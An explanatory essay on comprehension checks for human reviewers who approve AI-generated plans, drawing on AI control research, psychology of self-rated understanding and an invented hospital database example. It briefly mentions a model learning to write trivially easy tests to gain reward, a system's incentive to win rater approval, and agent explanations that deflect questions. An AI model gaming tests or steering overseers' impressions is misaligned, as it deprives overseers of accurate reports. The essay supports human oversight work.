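# Testing whether reviewers understand the AI plans they approve

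## Approving a plan and understanding it

Plan approval is a way of controlling AI systems that take actions. The system proposes a plan consisting of steps, their order and their expected effects. A person, called the reviewer, accepts or rejects the plan, and the system does not act until the reviewer accepts it. Approval is a safeguard only to the extent that the reviewer understood the plan, and a signature does not show whether they did. A comprehension check is any procedure that requires reviewers to show that they understand a plan instead of just saying that they do.

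People have reason to stop AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as databases and web browsers, before they act, because some wrong actions have harmful or irreversible effects. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that people who look only at an agent's outputs do not reliably catch the errors. Testing cannot catch every error in advance either, because developers build agents to be flexible and nobody can list every possible sequence of actions. The paper concludes that people must supervise agents while they run. Reviewers approve a plan before that stage, when correcting a mistake takes little more than time.

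### Propose, approve, execute

Eric Drexler, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, described a general form of this arrangement, which he called the open agency model. He contrasted it with an older picture in AI safety, in which a single agent makes its own plans, perhaps in secret, and carries them out itself. An open agency divides these jobs among different systems. Someone states a goal, several generative models draft competing plans (most of which are discarded), independent critics compare the drafts, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in small actions, each with a schedule and a budget. Monitors watch the results, and the plan changes accordingly. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler has people choose among the plans, with AI systems advising them on problems and trade-offs.

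Drexler's model describes roles, and he says explicitly that large and very capable AI models could fill any or all of them, so separating the planner from the reviewer doesn't limit how far the planner's competence exceeds the reviewer's. He relies instead on the form of the plan. The systems that execute a plan must be able to interpret it, so people may be able to read it too, though only "with caveats", and he considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. In forum comments, he added that people need to interpret the proposals more than the processes that produced them, and that evaluators should favour proposals whose explanations survive scrutiny.

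A reviewer can read an executable plan line by line and still miss a danger that arises from two lines together. The problem is worse in large projects. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* acknowledges that in human projects on the scale of spaceflight "No single person understands everything". When several reviewers each understand a part, it may be that none of them understands how the parts interact.

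### An invented example: the hospital database

The following case is invented. An AI system proposes to move a hospital's medication orders to a new database, in 40 steps. Four of them matter most:

- Step 12 stops entries in the old database.
- Step 18 copies the orders and opens the new system for ordering.
- Step 23 copies the allergy records.
- Step 31 deletes the old database.

Each step is sensible by itself, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong, but their order is dangerous. Between steps 18 and 23 the new system accepts orders without checking for allergies, so a doctor can prescribe penicillin to an allergic patient and see no warning. After step 31 the switch can't be undone. The repair is simple (copy the allergy records before opening the new system), but only a reviewer who has compared steps 18 and 23 will ask for it.

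Here, understanding a plan means being able to say what it does, why, and what would happen if circumstances changed. The hospital's reviewer would need to know that step 12 comes before the copying because otherwise staff could add orders to the old database that never reach the new one. The reviewer would also need to know that if the copying at step 23 fails halfway, the new system will keep taking orders without a complete allergy check until someone closes it.

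### Allowing only plans that people understand

One way to deal with plans that reviewers cannot follow is to keep the AI system from learning to make them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method with this aim, developed at Google DeepMind. The paper compares the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Other research on oversight tries to widen the spotlight, while this method keeps the system inside it.

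In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, training favours the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later rewards. A system can therefore learn an opening move that earns reward many steps later, for reasons its overseers cannot see. MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The system then maximises *r*<sub>I</sub> + *r*<sub>A</sub>, the immediate reward plus this forecast, called the approval. The forecast must not depend on what happened after the action, because otherwise the system could learn to bring about those outcomes by means the overseer does not understand.

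In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. The model trained with MONA received less reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests that were not used for training.

MONA makes a system less likely to find strategies that nobody understands, including good ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A system trained with MONA would be unlikely to find it. For this reason, and because today's risks are still limited, the researchers do not recommend the method for current systems.

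Applying the idea to single plans raises a further difficulty. MONA rewards what seems good to the overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the system still has an incentive to make a human rater think well of its actions. They advise designers to shrink each step until they can evaluate it accurately, but designers would need a way to find out how much an overseer can evaluate. The experiments do not provide one, because approval came from language models or a computed function, never from a person. Enforcing a rule that only understood plans may go ahead would require some test of understanding.

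### Why an approval proves so little

A reviewer's yes or no doesn't show whether they understand the plan. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, objects that a person who understands nothing about the matter can satisfy a procedure that calls only for approval or rejection.

He begins his argument by distinguishing two uses of language in delegating work, which he calls cybernetic and epistemic. Cybernetic language steers action and succeeds when what it calls for happens. Epistemic language conveys understanding and succeeds when it describes the world accurately and the hearer can check that it does. Clicking "approve" steers action but doesn't show what the reviewer knows.

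The AI system's explanation may be no better. Suppose a coding agent reports that it settled a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. The wording would be the same whether this was a true account or a phrase that heads off questions. A reviewer can tell more easily if the agent gives a checkable reason that would have been different in other circumstances, for instance that the older version still referred to a component that no longer exists.

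Lumbroso therefore defines a rubber stamp as an approval that would have come whatever the content. In the hospital case, a reviewer has rubber-stamped the plan if they would also have approved a version that deleted the old database at step 13 instead of step 31, before anyone had copied anything. Their signature looks exactly like that of a colleague who traced all 40 steps. Lumbroso accepts that even a one-word approval can follow real deliberation, provided that the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it.

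Lumbroso's remedy is to attach to each consequential choice the condition that would have reversed it. A second reader, given only this record, predicts whether a stated change to the task would change the choice. The tester then gives the changed task to the same AI model and compares the result with the prediction. This tests the record of the AI system's choices rather than the reviewer, although a reviewer could answer the same kind of question. The proposal comes from a position paper, and Lumbroso has not yet run the test. The record is also hard to fill in properly. When he audited ten such conditions from his own practice, all ten gave the consequences of being wrong instead of the event that would reverse the choice.

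Lumbroso cites a study of criminal sentencing in Virginia by Stevenson and Doleac as evidence about people. For some low-risk offenders, judges saw a ticked box recommending an alternative to prison. Both following and ignoring the recommendation counted as complying with the guidelines, so judges did not have to give a written reason for either choice. Black defendants received sentences 12 to 24% longer than White defendants with the same risk score. Lumbroso stresses that the study cannot show that requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap. It does show that qualified people made consequential decisions for years under a procedure that left no record of whether they had considered each choice or acted out of habit. The pattern appeared only when economists analysed the cases in bulk.

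In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an AI agent on six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then executed it, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. Taking part helped people fix flawed plans and execution errors, but it did not make their trust better match whether the outcome was right. He and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong plans misled them. Taking part also demanded more mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions and made the plan worse in some tasks. The study measured trust rather than understanding, but it gives little reason to assume that a reviewer who has worked on a plan can tell whether it is right.

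Users of Claude Code, a programming assistant, approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users evidently form opinions about plans, but a rejection doesn't show that they understood the plan. They can reject one because it is too long, or because they changed their minds, without having worked out what it would do.

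Anthropic also ran an experiment that comes close to testing for a rubber stamp in Lumbroso's sense. It replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and 143 of them (13.6%) stopped it. The share who stopped it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, a single command is much smaller than a plan, and the company published the figures to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check by default. Even so, most of these approvals did not depend on what the testers were approving.

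### The parts of a comprehension check

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand what those systems can and cannot do, but it does not specify well how much they must understand, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Whoever designs a check therefore has to set the standard a reviewer must meet, and has six decisions to make. The right-hand column gives one possible set of answers for the invented hospital plan.

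| Part of the check | One choice for the hospital plan |
|---|---|
| What the examiner asks | "What happens to an order that a doctor enters just after step 18?" |
| Who asks | A colleague who had no part in commissioning the plan |
| When | Before approval, and again if the plan changes |
| With what aids | The plan open on the desk, no AI assistant |
| How the examiner scores the answer | A pass only if the reviewer notices that the allergy records are still missing |
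| What follows a failure | The plan waits while the reviewer studies it again and answers a fresh question |

A change in any row changes how well a pass shows that the reviewer understands the plan. If the reviewer is allowed to consult an AI assistant, a good answer may come from the assistant. If the person asking the questions wants the migration finished by Friday, they will tend to score generously. The last row determines whether the check can block the work or only provide information. In the oral audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI laboratories, for example, a failing grade stops the work.

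All six decisions concern the reviewer and do not establish whether the plan is good. A reviewer may fully understand the gap between steps 18 and 23 and still approve the plan because the hospital will do the work at night, with a pharmacist checking every order by hand. That judgement is informed, whether or not it is a good one.

### False passes and false fails

A check can produce a false pass, where a reviewer passes without understanding the plan, or a false fail, where a reviewer understands the plan but fails.

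The harm from a false pass depends on the plan. If the plan is sound, nothing goes wrong, so the error is easy to overlook. If it is faulty, the hospital runs without allergy checks during steps 18 to 23, and once step 31 is complete it cannot return to the old system. A false pass also does indirect harm, because a passed check carries more authority than a signature alone and so gives colleagues who might have looked at the plan themselves a reason not to.

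A false fail wastes the time of the reviewer, the examiner and everyone waiting for the plan. The delay can also be dangerous if the old database is failing. Repeated false fails give people a motive to get round the check, and experience with permission requests suggests that they will act on it. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed these requests or turned them off for shell commands, even though answering one takes a single click.

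Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers carry out 100 reviews and do not understand the plan in 40 of them. The check wrongly passes a quarter of those 40 and wrongly fails a tenth of the other 60. Then 64 reviews end in a pass, 10 of them without understanding, and 6 reviewers who did understand have to start again. About 16% of the passes are without understanding, compared with 40% if all 100 reviewers had simply approved the plan. Harder questions or stricter scoring would normally reduce false passes and increase false fails, and how strict to be depends on how much harm each error does. A hospital should accept many false fails to avoid one false pass for a step like deleting the old database, but not for a change that staff can reverse in a minute.

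However, the hospital would see only 64 passes and 36 failures, which could come from a very good check or a very bad one. To estimate either error, it needs other evidence of who understood the plan.

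## Why reviewers' own ratings of their understanding mislead

Psychologists have found since 2002 that people often can't tell how well they understand something. This limits the easiest way to find out who understood a plan, which is to ask the reviewers. A hospital could, for example, have each reviewer rate their own understanding from 1 to 7 before signing, and hold back any plan whose reviewer gave less than 5. This takes seconds and needs no examiner, but it works only if reviewers can judge their own understanding.

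### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University reported the original experiments in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They first taught participants to use a 7-point scale. The training used a crossbow as its example, according to Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, and showed what someone with a low, middling or high understanding would be able to explain about it. The later steps, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes them, were these:

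1. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
2. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, saying how each step caused the next.
3. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
4. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Participants rated their understanding lower after giving explanations than before. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that people overestimate how deeply they understand mechanisms and notice this only when they try to explain them. The researchers called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

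Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, asked 50 people to explain mental disorders such as depression and schizophrenia, and their average rating of their own understanding fell from 2.98 to 2.31. Another 50 people instead listed as many characteristics of each disorder as they could, and their average barely changed, from 2.97 to 3.02. A reviewer who summarises each step of a plan is doing something closer to listing than to explaining, and may well finish just as confident as before.

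The Skeptophilia blog post *The illusion of understanding* (2015) quotes Rozenblit and Keil as finding that warning people about a test made the drop in their self-ratings smaller but did not remove it. Reviewers who expect to be questioned may therefore rate their understanding a little more realistically.

The illusion appears by second grade. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. The second and fourth graders overrated their understanding of devices and lowered their ratings after trying to explain them, but they did not overrate their knowledge of procedures.

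Choosing expert reviewers does not reliably solve the problem. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) found that more educated people accurately judged their ability to explain familiar topics, but that similar people overrated their ability to explain topics from the subject they had studied at college. A third experiment traced this to people not realising how much detail they had forgotten. An engineer who studied databases fifteen years ago and has managed people ever since is in a similar position when reviewing a database migration plan. The finding applies less to someone who does such migrations every month and has had no time to forget.

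Reviewers hold some power over other people's work. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) tested whether power makes people overrate their understanding more, in three studies with 607 people in all. Power had only a small effect on this overrating, though it made people more overconfident in general.

### Is a plan a procedure or a mechanism?

Rozenblit and Keil found no such overrating for procedures, such as how to cook pasta, and much less of it for facts, such as national capitals, and stories, such as film plots, according to the summary in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011). This matters because a plan looks like a procedure.

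People can usually test their knowledge of a fact immediately, for example by trying to name the capital of Peru. Procedures are also easy to judge, because they are routine and people recall them readily, an explanation that *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* takes from Rozenblit and Keil. People have no such quick test of whether they understand a mechanism. They see the outer parts and overlook the hidden ones, or they mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it works. Most drivers can describe how to drive a car, but they may not be able to describe what happens under the bonnet.

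A plan contains both kinds of knowledge. The list of steps is a procedure, and the reasons the steps work and come in that order form a causal explanation. The hospital's reviewer could recite all 40 steps correctly, and be rightly confident of that, without seeing how the order of two of them affects patients. The self-rating would then accurately reflect the reviewer's knowledge of the procedure but overstate their more important understanding of how the plan affects patients.

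Even for the list of steps, reviewers' ratings of their understanding may be less reliable than people's ratings of how well they understand a recipe. People had carried out the procedures in these experiments many times, whereas an AI system's plan is usually new to its reviewer. Political policies may be a closer comparison, since a policy is also a proposed course of action with expected effects. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* used a much larger sample than earlier studies and found that people rated their understanding of a policy lower after they tried to explain it.

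The boundary between kinds of knowledge is less firm than the original results suggested. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, again found no illusion for common procedures but did find one for familiar film plots. A further experiment added common procedures to a set of items that had previously produced the illusion, and the illusion disappeared. People's ratings of one thing seem to depend partly on what else they are rating. A questionnaire that mixes easy questions about how to do something with hard ones about why it works could therefore eliminate the drop in ratings without improving anyone's understanding.

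### Explaining one thing lowers the ratings of others

The usual account of the drop is that explaining a zipper shows people the gaps in their knowledge of zippers. If so, it should not change how well they think they understand helicopters. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues tested this in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023), which reports three experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people recruited online. Participants rated their understanding of six items, explained one and rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item. The second experiment used only devices, while the third also included natural phenomena and economic questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American.

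| Experiment | What participants did | What they rated | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Explained one item | The item explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| Second | Explained one item | The other five | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| Second | Copied a text | All six | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| Third | Explained one item | The item explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| Third | Explained one item | The other five | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
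| Third | Copied a text | All six | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

Explaining one item lowered the ratings of the others too. Copying a text about furniture also lowered ratings, by about half as much as explaining did in the second experiment. So some of the drop comes from answering the same question twice. Meyers and colleagues suggest that people may take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. In the third experiment, explaining an item lowered its rating only 0.06 points more than copying lowered ratings in the control group. People who explained how snow forms or how a speedometer works rated their understanding of that item higher afterwards, while their ratings of the other items fell.

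Wilson found a similar spread with a different design, in which 69 students explained six devices out of twelve. Ratings fell for both sets, and they fell further for the devices that the students had not explained. (Meyers and colleagues warn against drawing that second conclusion from their own figures, because the pattern varied from item to item.)

Explaining something probably has two effects, a view the Waterloo thesis supports. It shows people particular gaps in their understanding of what they explained, and it temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable in general. The author used ChatGPT to score the quality of the explanations. For the explained item, self-ratings dropped more when people had overrated themselves by more, but the analysis found no such connection for the other items. So the drop for the explained item partly reflects how well people understood it and partly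 reflects an unrelated loss of confidence.

### Why a check should not rely on the drop

An organisation might want to turn the experiment into a comprehension check. Reviewers would rate their understanding of the plan, write out how it works and rate themselves again, and a large drop in their rating would count as a failure. Nobody would have to read the explanations, which is the part that takes the most work.

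Such a check would make mistakes in both directions. Suppose one reviewer gives a 6, writes a confident but wrong explanation, and gives a 6 again. A second reviewer gives a 6, explains the plan correctly, realizes how much could go wrong with any migration, and gives a 4. The check passes the first reviewer and fails the second. It also passes a third reviewer, who understands almost nothing, admits it, and gives a 1 both times. Reading the three explanations would quickly show who understood the plan.

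Changes in self-ratings are also weaker evidence about a single person than the averages suggest. People choose whole numbers on the scale, so an average drop of 0.36 could mean that about one person in three lowered their rating by a point and the rest didn't change theirs. That is enough to show an effect in a group of 156, but not to determine whether a particular reviewer understood a particular plan.

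The second rating is still a self-rating, and it may depend more on what people think of their explanation than on what the explanation contains. In Wilson's first experiment, research assistants counted the causal links in each explanation, meaning statements that one part acts on another. Students who gave fewer links lowered their ratings more, as did those who thought their explanations less complete. In the best-fitting model for the second experiment, students' own sense of completeness still predicted the drop, but the number of links no longer did. A reviewer who is satisfied with a bad explanation has little reason to lower the rating.

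Repeating the check would weaken it further. In that second experiment, 133 students came back after about a week. Their ratings for the devices they had explained had risen slightly but were still below their starting level. They rated six new devices about as low, and their ratings for those they then explained did not drop significantly (from 2.91 to 2.82). Wilson suggests that the ratings had already fallen so low that they had little room to drop further. If reviewers react in the same way, a check based on the drop would produce fewer failures from the second week on, and someone reading the figures could mistake this for better understanding.

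### When an AI system supplies the explanation

An AI system can usually explain its plan and answer a reviewer's questions. This help may improve the reviewer's understanding, but it may also raise their self-rating without doing so. In four experiments, Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, told people about unfamiliar natural phenomena without explaining them. People rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon, but only if the scientists' explanation was available to them and not secret. They seem to have counted knowledge they could access as their own. An earlier experiment by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, which Zeveney and Marsh describe, supports this interpretation. People who had just searched the internet for some explanations felt more able to explain quite different things.

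By analogy, a button that lets reviewers ask the AI system for its reasons could make them feel better informed before they press it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts, but does not show experimentally, that easy access to answers from search engines and AI will strengthen the illusion of understanding, especially when people mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. Explanations can also mislead people who did not ask for them. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners who watch someone explain something are particularly prone to overrate their understanding, because they assume that following what happens means knowing why it happens.

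In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion among people without a technical background who used explanations of an AI system. They ran a supervised study with 40 participants and an online one with 107. Each explanation showed how much each input had raised or lowered a single prediction, and participants had to infer from several of these how the system behaved in general. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because current agents defend their plans in fluent prose instead of showing a table of numbers beside a prediction. It still shows that people can overrate what they have learned from an explanation that is accurate but incomplete.

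### What self-ratings can still be used for

Self-ratings can still be useful. In a programming experiment by Oertel and colleagues (2026), they tracked performance, although most were at the top of the scale. When nearly everyone gives a high rating, a high rating is weak evidence that a particular reviewer understands the plan, but a low one is more informative. An organisation can treat a low rating as a reason to pause before involving an examiner. Reviewers who say they do not follow a plan should get a better explanation or hand the plan to someone else.

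The wording of the question affects how people rate their understanding. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had 83 students rate their understanding of several objects and then explain a zipper and a manual air pump. Some students rated their understanding in general, as in the original experiments, and others rated how well they understood the physical workings. Asking about the physical workings removed the illusion for the pump and reduced it for the zipper. But in the second experiment by Meyers and colleagues, ratings fell even though people had been instructed to consider whether they could say how each step causes the next. A precise question therefore helps, but the answer still isn't safe to rely on. "How well could you explain what happens if the copying stops halfway?" is a better question for a reviewer than "How well do you understand this plan?"

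An examiner can also use ratings of separate parts of a plan to decide where to begin. If a reviewer gives most of the steps a 6 and the order of two of them a 3, the examiner should ask about the order first, and then about at least one of the parts the reviewer felt sure of. Over many reviews, the organisation can compare the ratings with the scored answers and learn whose ratings deserve some trust. But it should not count a high rating towards a pass, because reviewers who learn that a 4 causes another day's delay will soon start giving a 6.

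## Telling recall from a working grasp of the plan

Reviewers' ratings of their own understanding are weak evidence, so an examiner has to ask them about the plan itself. A pass can show either that reviewers remember the steps or that they understand how the steps affect one another, depending on which the questions test.

### What a text says and what it describes

The psychologist Walter Kintsch explained how someone can know a text well and still not understand what it describes. In his account, as Graesser and Zwaan summarise it, comprehension produces three representations. The surface code is the exact wording, which readers usually remember only for the latest clause. The textbase holds the stated content without the wording, plus the few inferences that make the text coherent. The situation model represents what the text is about. Van Dijk and Kintsch's 1983 definition, quoted by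 Gernsbacher, includes the events, actions and people in the situation.

A reviewer with a good textbase knows that step 18 opens the new system for ordering and step 23 copies the allergy records. With a situation model, a reviewer can picture a doctor ordering penicillin at step 20, before the new system has the allergy records. Wolfe and Bowdle (2024) write in *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs* that this distinction has influenced reading research for four decades, but that fewer people have recognised its uses in teaching.

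Perrig and Kintsch (1985), in *Propositional and situational representations of text*, tested the difference with descriptions of a fictitious town. One text described the layout geographically and the other gave driving directions, but both contained the same information. In the first experiment, people recalled the texts quite well but had little ability to infer spatial relations that the texts had not stated. In the second, with simpler texts, people could make such inferences, especially when the question took the same form as the text they had read. Perrig and Kintsch concluded that recall depends on a textbase, whereas inference requires a situation model.

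The town in these texts stays the same, but each step of a plan changes the thing it describes, so a reviewer of the hospital plan has to keep track of a series of situations, which is probably harder. The second experiment also suggests that when many reviewers fail the inference questions, the problem may be the plan. The hospital could send it back to be simplified before looking for better reviewers.

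AI systems usually write plans step by step, like driving directions, but a question such as "Where are the allergy records at midnight?" is more like a question about a map. Some reviewers who understand the plan will find it hard to convert from one form to the other, so an examiner who asks only map-like questions will wrongly fail some of them.

Andy Matuschak's notes on a 1994 article by Kintsch describe a related finding about outlines read before a text. Outlines organised like the text were better for memory, but outlines organised differently were much better for inference. For the hospital plan, an outline of the second kind could follow each type of record through the whole migration instead of repeating the steps in order. The notes also quote Kintsch's warning that knowledgeable readers can find a text so easy that they feel they understand it without working out the details.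 An experienced database engineer could make the same mistake when reading a fluent, tidy plan from an AI system.

### Freezing a simulation to question the operator

Mica Endsley, an engineer who worked on fighter cockpits, made a similar division for people who control fast-changing systems. Her 1995 theory of situation awareness has three levels. Operators notice the relevant facts, understand what those facts mean together, and predict what will happen next. A pilot may read another aircraft's height and heading, realise that it is on a converging course, and foresee where the two paths will cross. An operator can succeed at the first level and fail at the other two.

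Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique to measure this. The tester freezes a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict and blanks the screens. The operator answers questions on all three levels, and the tester compares the answers with the simulation's record. Then the simulation continues.

Endsley also published tests of the method in 1995. She found no sign that the freezes changed how well pilots performed, and five or six minutes after a freeze, pilots could still report what they had known about the situation. In a large review in 2021, she concluded that the scores vary with equipment and training and are related to how well people do the task. She was reviewing her own method, so her conclusion needs support from other researchers, but it rests on many experiments that other people ran.

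The main criticism is that blank screens turn the exercise into a memory test. A competent pilot may not remember an altitude because the instrument showing it is always in view. Francis Durso and colleagues therefore developed an alternative that leaves the displays on and measures how quickly the operator answers. Endsley replies that people who understand a situation remember its important features, and her review found little evidence that forgetting distorts the scores.

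Examiners testing reviewers on a plan can largely avoid this dispute, because the plan does not change while someone reads it and they can leave it open in front of the reviewer. Recall questions then show only that the reviewer can find a line in a document, so passing has to depend on questions the text does not answer directly.

Examiners can still borrow the freeze. They pick a step at random and ask the reviewer to suppose that the work has just stopped there. Suppose they pick step 20 of the hospital plan:

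- For noticing, they ask which system is accepting orders. The answer is the new one.
- For understanding, they ask whether a doctor can rely on it to warn about a penicillin allergy. The doctor can't, because the allergy records are still in the old database.
- For projecting, they ask whether the problem will be over once step 23 has copied those records.

The last question is the hardest. If the new system checks for allergies only when a doctor enters an order, it will never check the orders that doctors entered between steps 18 and 23. A reviewer who sees this will ask for an extra step to check those orders. Choosing the step at random also discourages reviewers from studying only the steps that look dangerous.

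### Writing questions for the hospital plan

A useful set of questions varies in depth, so that the answers show where a reviewer's understanding stops. An inference question asks for something that follows from several steps of the plan but isn't stated in any one of them. A transfer question goes further by changing the plan or its circumstances.

| Type | Question | Correct answer | Likely answer after skimming |
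|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | At which step is the old database deleted? | Step 31 | Step 31 |
| Inference | The copy proves corrupt at step 33. Can you go back? | Not by this plan, because step 31 deleted the original; only a separate backup would help | Yes, by reopening the old database |
| Transfer | What changes if steps 18 and 23 are swapped? | The new system has the allergy records before it takes orders, but it opens later | Nothing, because both sets of records still reach the new system |

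A full answer to the transfer question has two parts. The first is that swapping the steps closes the dangerous gap, and a reviewer who says so has understood the most important thing about the plan. The second is that the wards would need paper forms for longer. Step 12 stops entries in the old database, so doctors have no electronic ordering from then until step 18 in the original order, or until step 23 after the swap. The examiner should decide before the session whether the first part alone is enough to pass, because it is tempting to be generous afterwards.

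A reviewer has an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question like the one about step 33. It is better to ask for the last step after which the hospital can return to the old database without losing any orders. A reviewer who remembers only the deletion will say step 30. The right answer is step 17, because from step 18 onwards new orders exist only in the new system. This answer is harder to guess, and the examiner can see from the wrong answer what the reviewer has missed.

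### How programmers did on different types of question

None of the reading or programming studies described here used such a set of questions to test people approving an AI system's plan. The closest experiments tested programmers who had worked with AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for writing code that does several things at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. Half could use an AI assistant that could produce the complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The quiz had conceptual questions about the ideas behind the library, code-reading questions about what a piece of code does, and debugging questions about what is wrong with a piece of code and why.

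The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is 15% of the available points, although Shen and Tamkin report it as 17%. The summary from Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive, but they offer a plausible explanation. Both groups read code during the tasks, but the group without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them. If the pattern holds for plans, an examiner who asks only what each step does will miss much of the difference between a reviewer who has worked through a plan and one who has only read it.

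How people used the assistant also seems to matter. Four developers who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write the code, then asked follow-up questions about the code, and averaged 86%. These groups are too small to show that the questions caused the higher scores. The quiz also tested knowledge of a library, which is more general than understanding one particular plan.

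In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their files directly and let them accept or reject the changes. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without access to it, apart from any snippets included in the questions. Their average scores were as follows.

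| What the question asked | Type | With the agent | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements are in your code? | Recall | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | Recall | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of your code for? | Reasoning | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | Reasoning | 74% | 75% |

Students who had used the agent did worse at recognising their code and at explaining its purpose. These two results are worrying for approval, because accepting and rejecting an agent's changes is close to what a reviewer does. Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file scored 78% overall, and those who let changes through by typing the next request scored 62%. But the first group also tended to know more about web programming beforehand.

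In the last row, the two groups did equally well on questions about a change, even though these look like transfer questions. This result does not fit the idea that deeper questions expose shallow understanding. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves. Neither group came close to a perfect score, which counts somewhat against the questions being too easy. The sample is also small, so the results are compatible with a true gap of up to about 18 percentage points.

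The choice of questions may also help explain the result. One question showed students the code that looks up part of the page by its label and asked what would happen if the label changed in only one place. Anyone who knows JavaScript can work out that the code would no longer find that part, even if they have never seen the website. This can't fully explain the result, because the questions about purpose also came with the relevant code and did separate the groups. Still, a "what if" question tests understanding of a particular plan only if the answer depends on that plan.

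The chatbot group's 96% recall result partly reflects authorship, since people remember sentences and code they have written. A reviewer does not write the AI system's plan, so they should not fail for being unable to tell its wording from a close paraphrase. The students' self-ratings also predicted their scores better than the research on everyday devices would suggest, accounting for about a third of the variation.

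### Asking students about programs that already work

Programming teachers have asked similar questions for some years, called "questions about learners' code". The teacher or an automatic system asks a student about a program the student submitted instead of about programming in general. Researchers outside education have rarely done this. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, looked through an earlier survey of 95 experiments on understanding code and found none that measured how well people understood their own code.

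Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen, in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (2021), asked students in an open online course to explain the structure and execution of small programs they had just submitted. About a third struggled. Answering correctly was also more closely related to later success in the course than submitting a correct program was. The students were beginners, so the one-third figure is weak evidence about professional reviewers. But they had an advantage that reviewers of AI plans lack, because they had written the programs themselves.

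Working code has since become even weaker evidence, because a student can get it from an AI system. Mahmoud (2026), in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, reviews this research and recommends collecting evidence of understanding after the code is finished, for example by asking students to trace what a program does or to change it some time later. An examiner can test a reviewer the same way. For example, a week after the approval but before the migration, the hospital might learn that one ward must keep using the old database until morning. The examiner could then ask which steps have to move, which the reviewer can't answer from memory of last week's discussion alone.

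### Checking that the questions measure depth

A question can seem to test understanding and still be answerable by someone who doesn't understand the plan. Before relying on a set of questions, the organisation should try it on people whose understanding it already roughly knows. If the questions work, people who have not read the plan should fail, people who have skimmed it for five minutes should pass little beyond the recall questions, and the plan's designers should pass everything.

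Each group can reveal a different fault in the questions. If people who have not read the plan do well, either the wording gives the answers away or general knowledge is enough. For example, any engineer will say yes to "Should the hospital make a backup before deleting the database?" without reading the plan. The people in this group need the same professional background as the reviewers. Accountants would fail almost any question about databases, so their low scores would not show that the questions require reading the plan. If skimmers pass the transfer questions, the plan probably states the answers somewhere. If designers fail, the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong.

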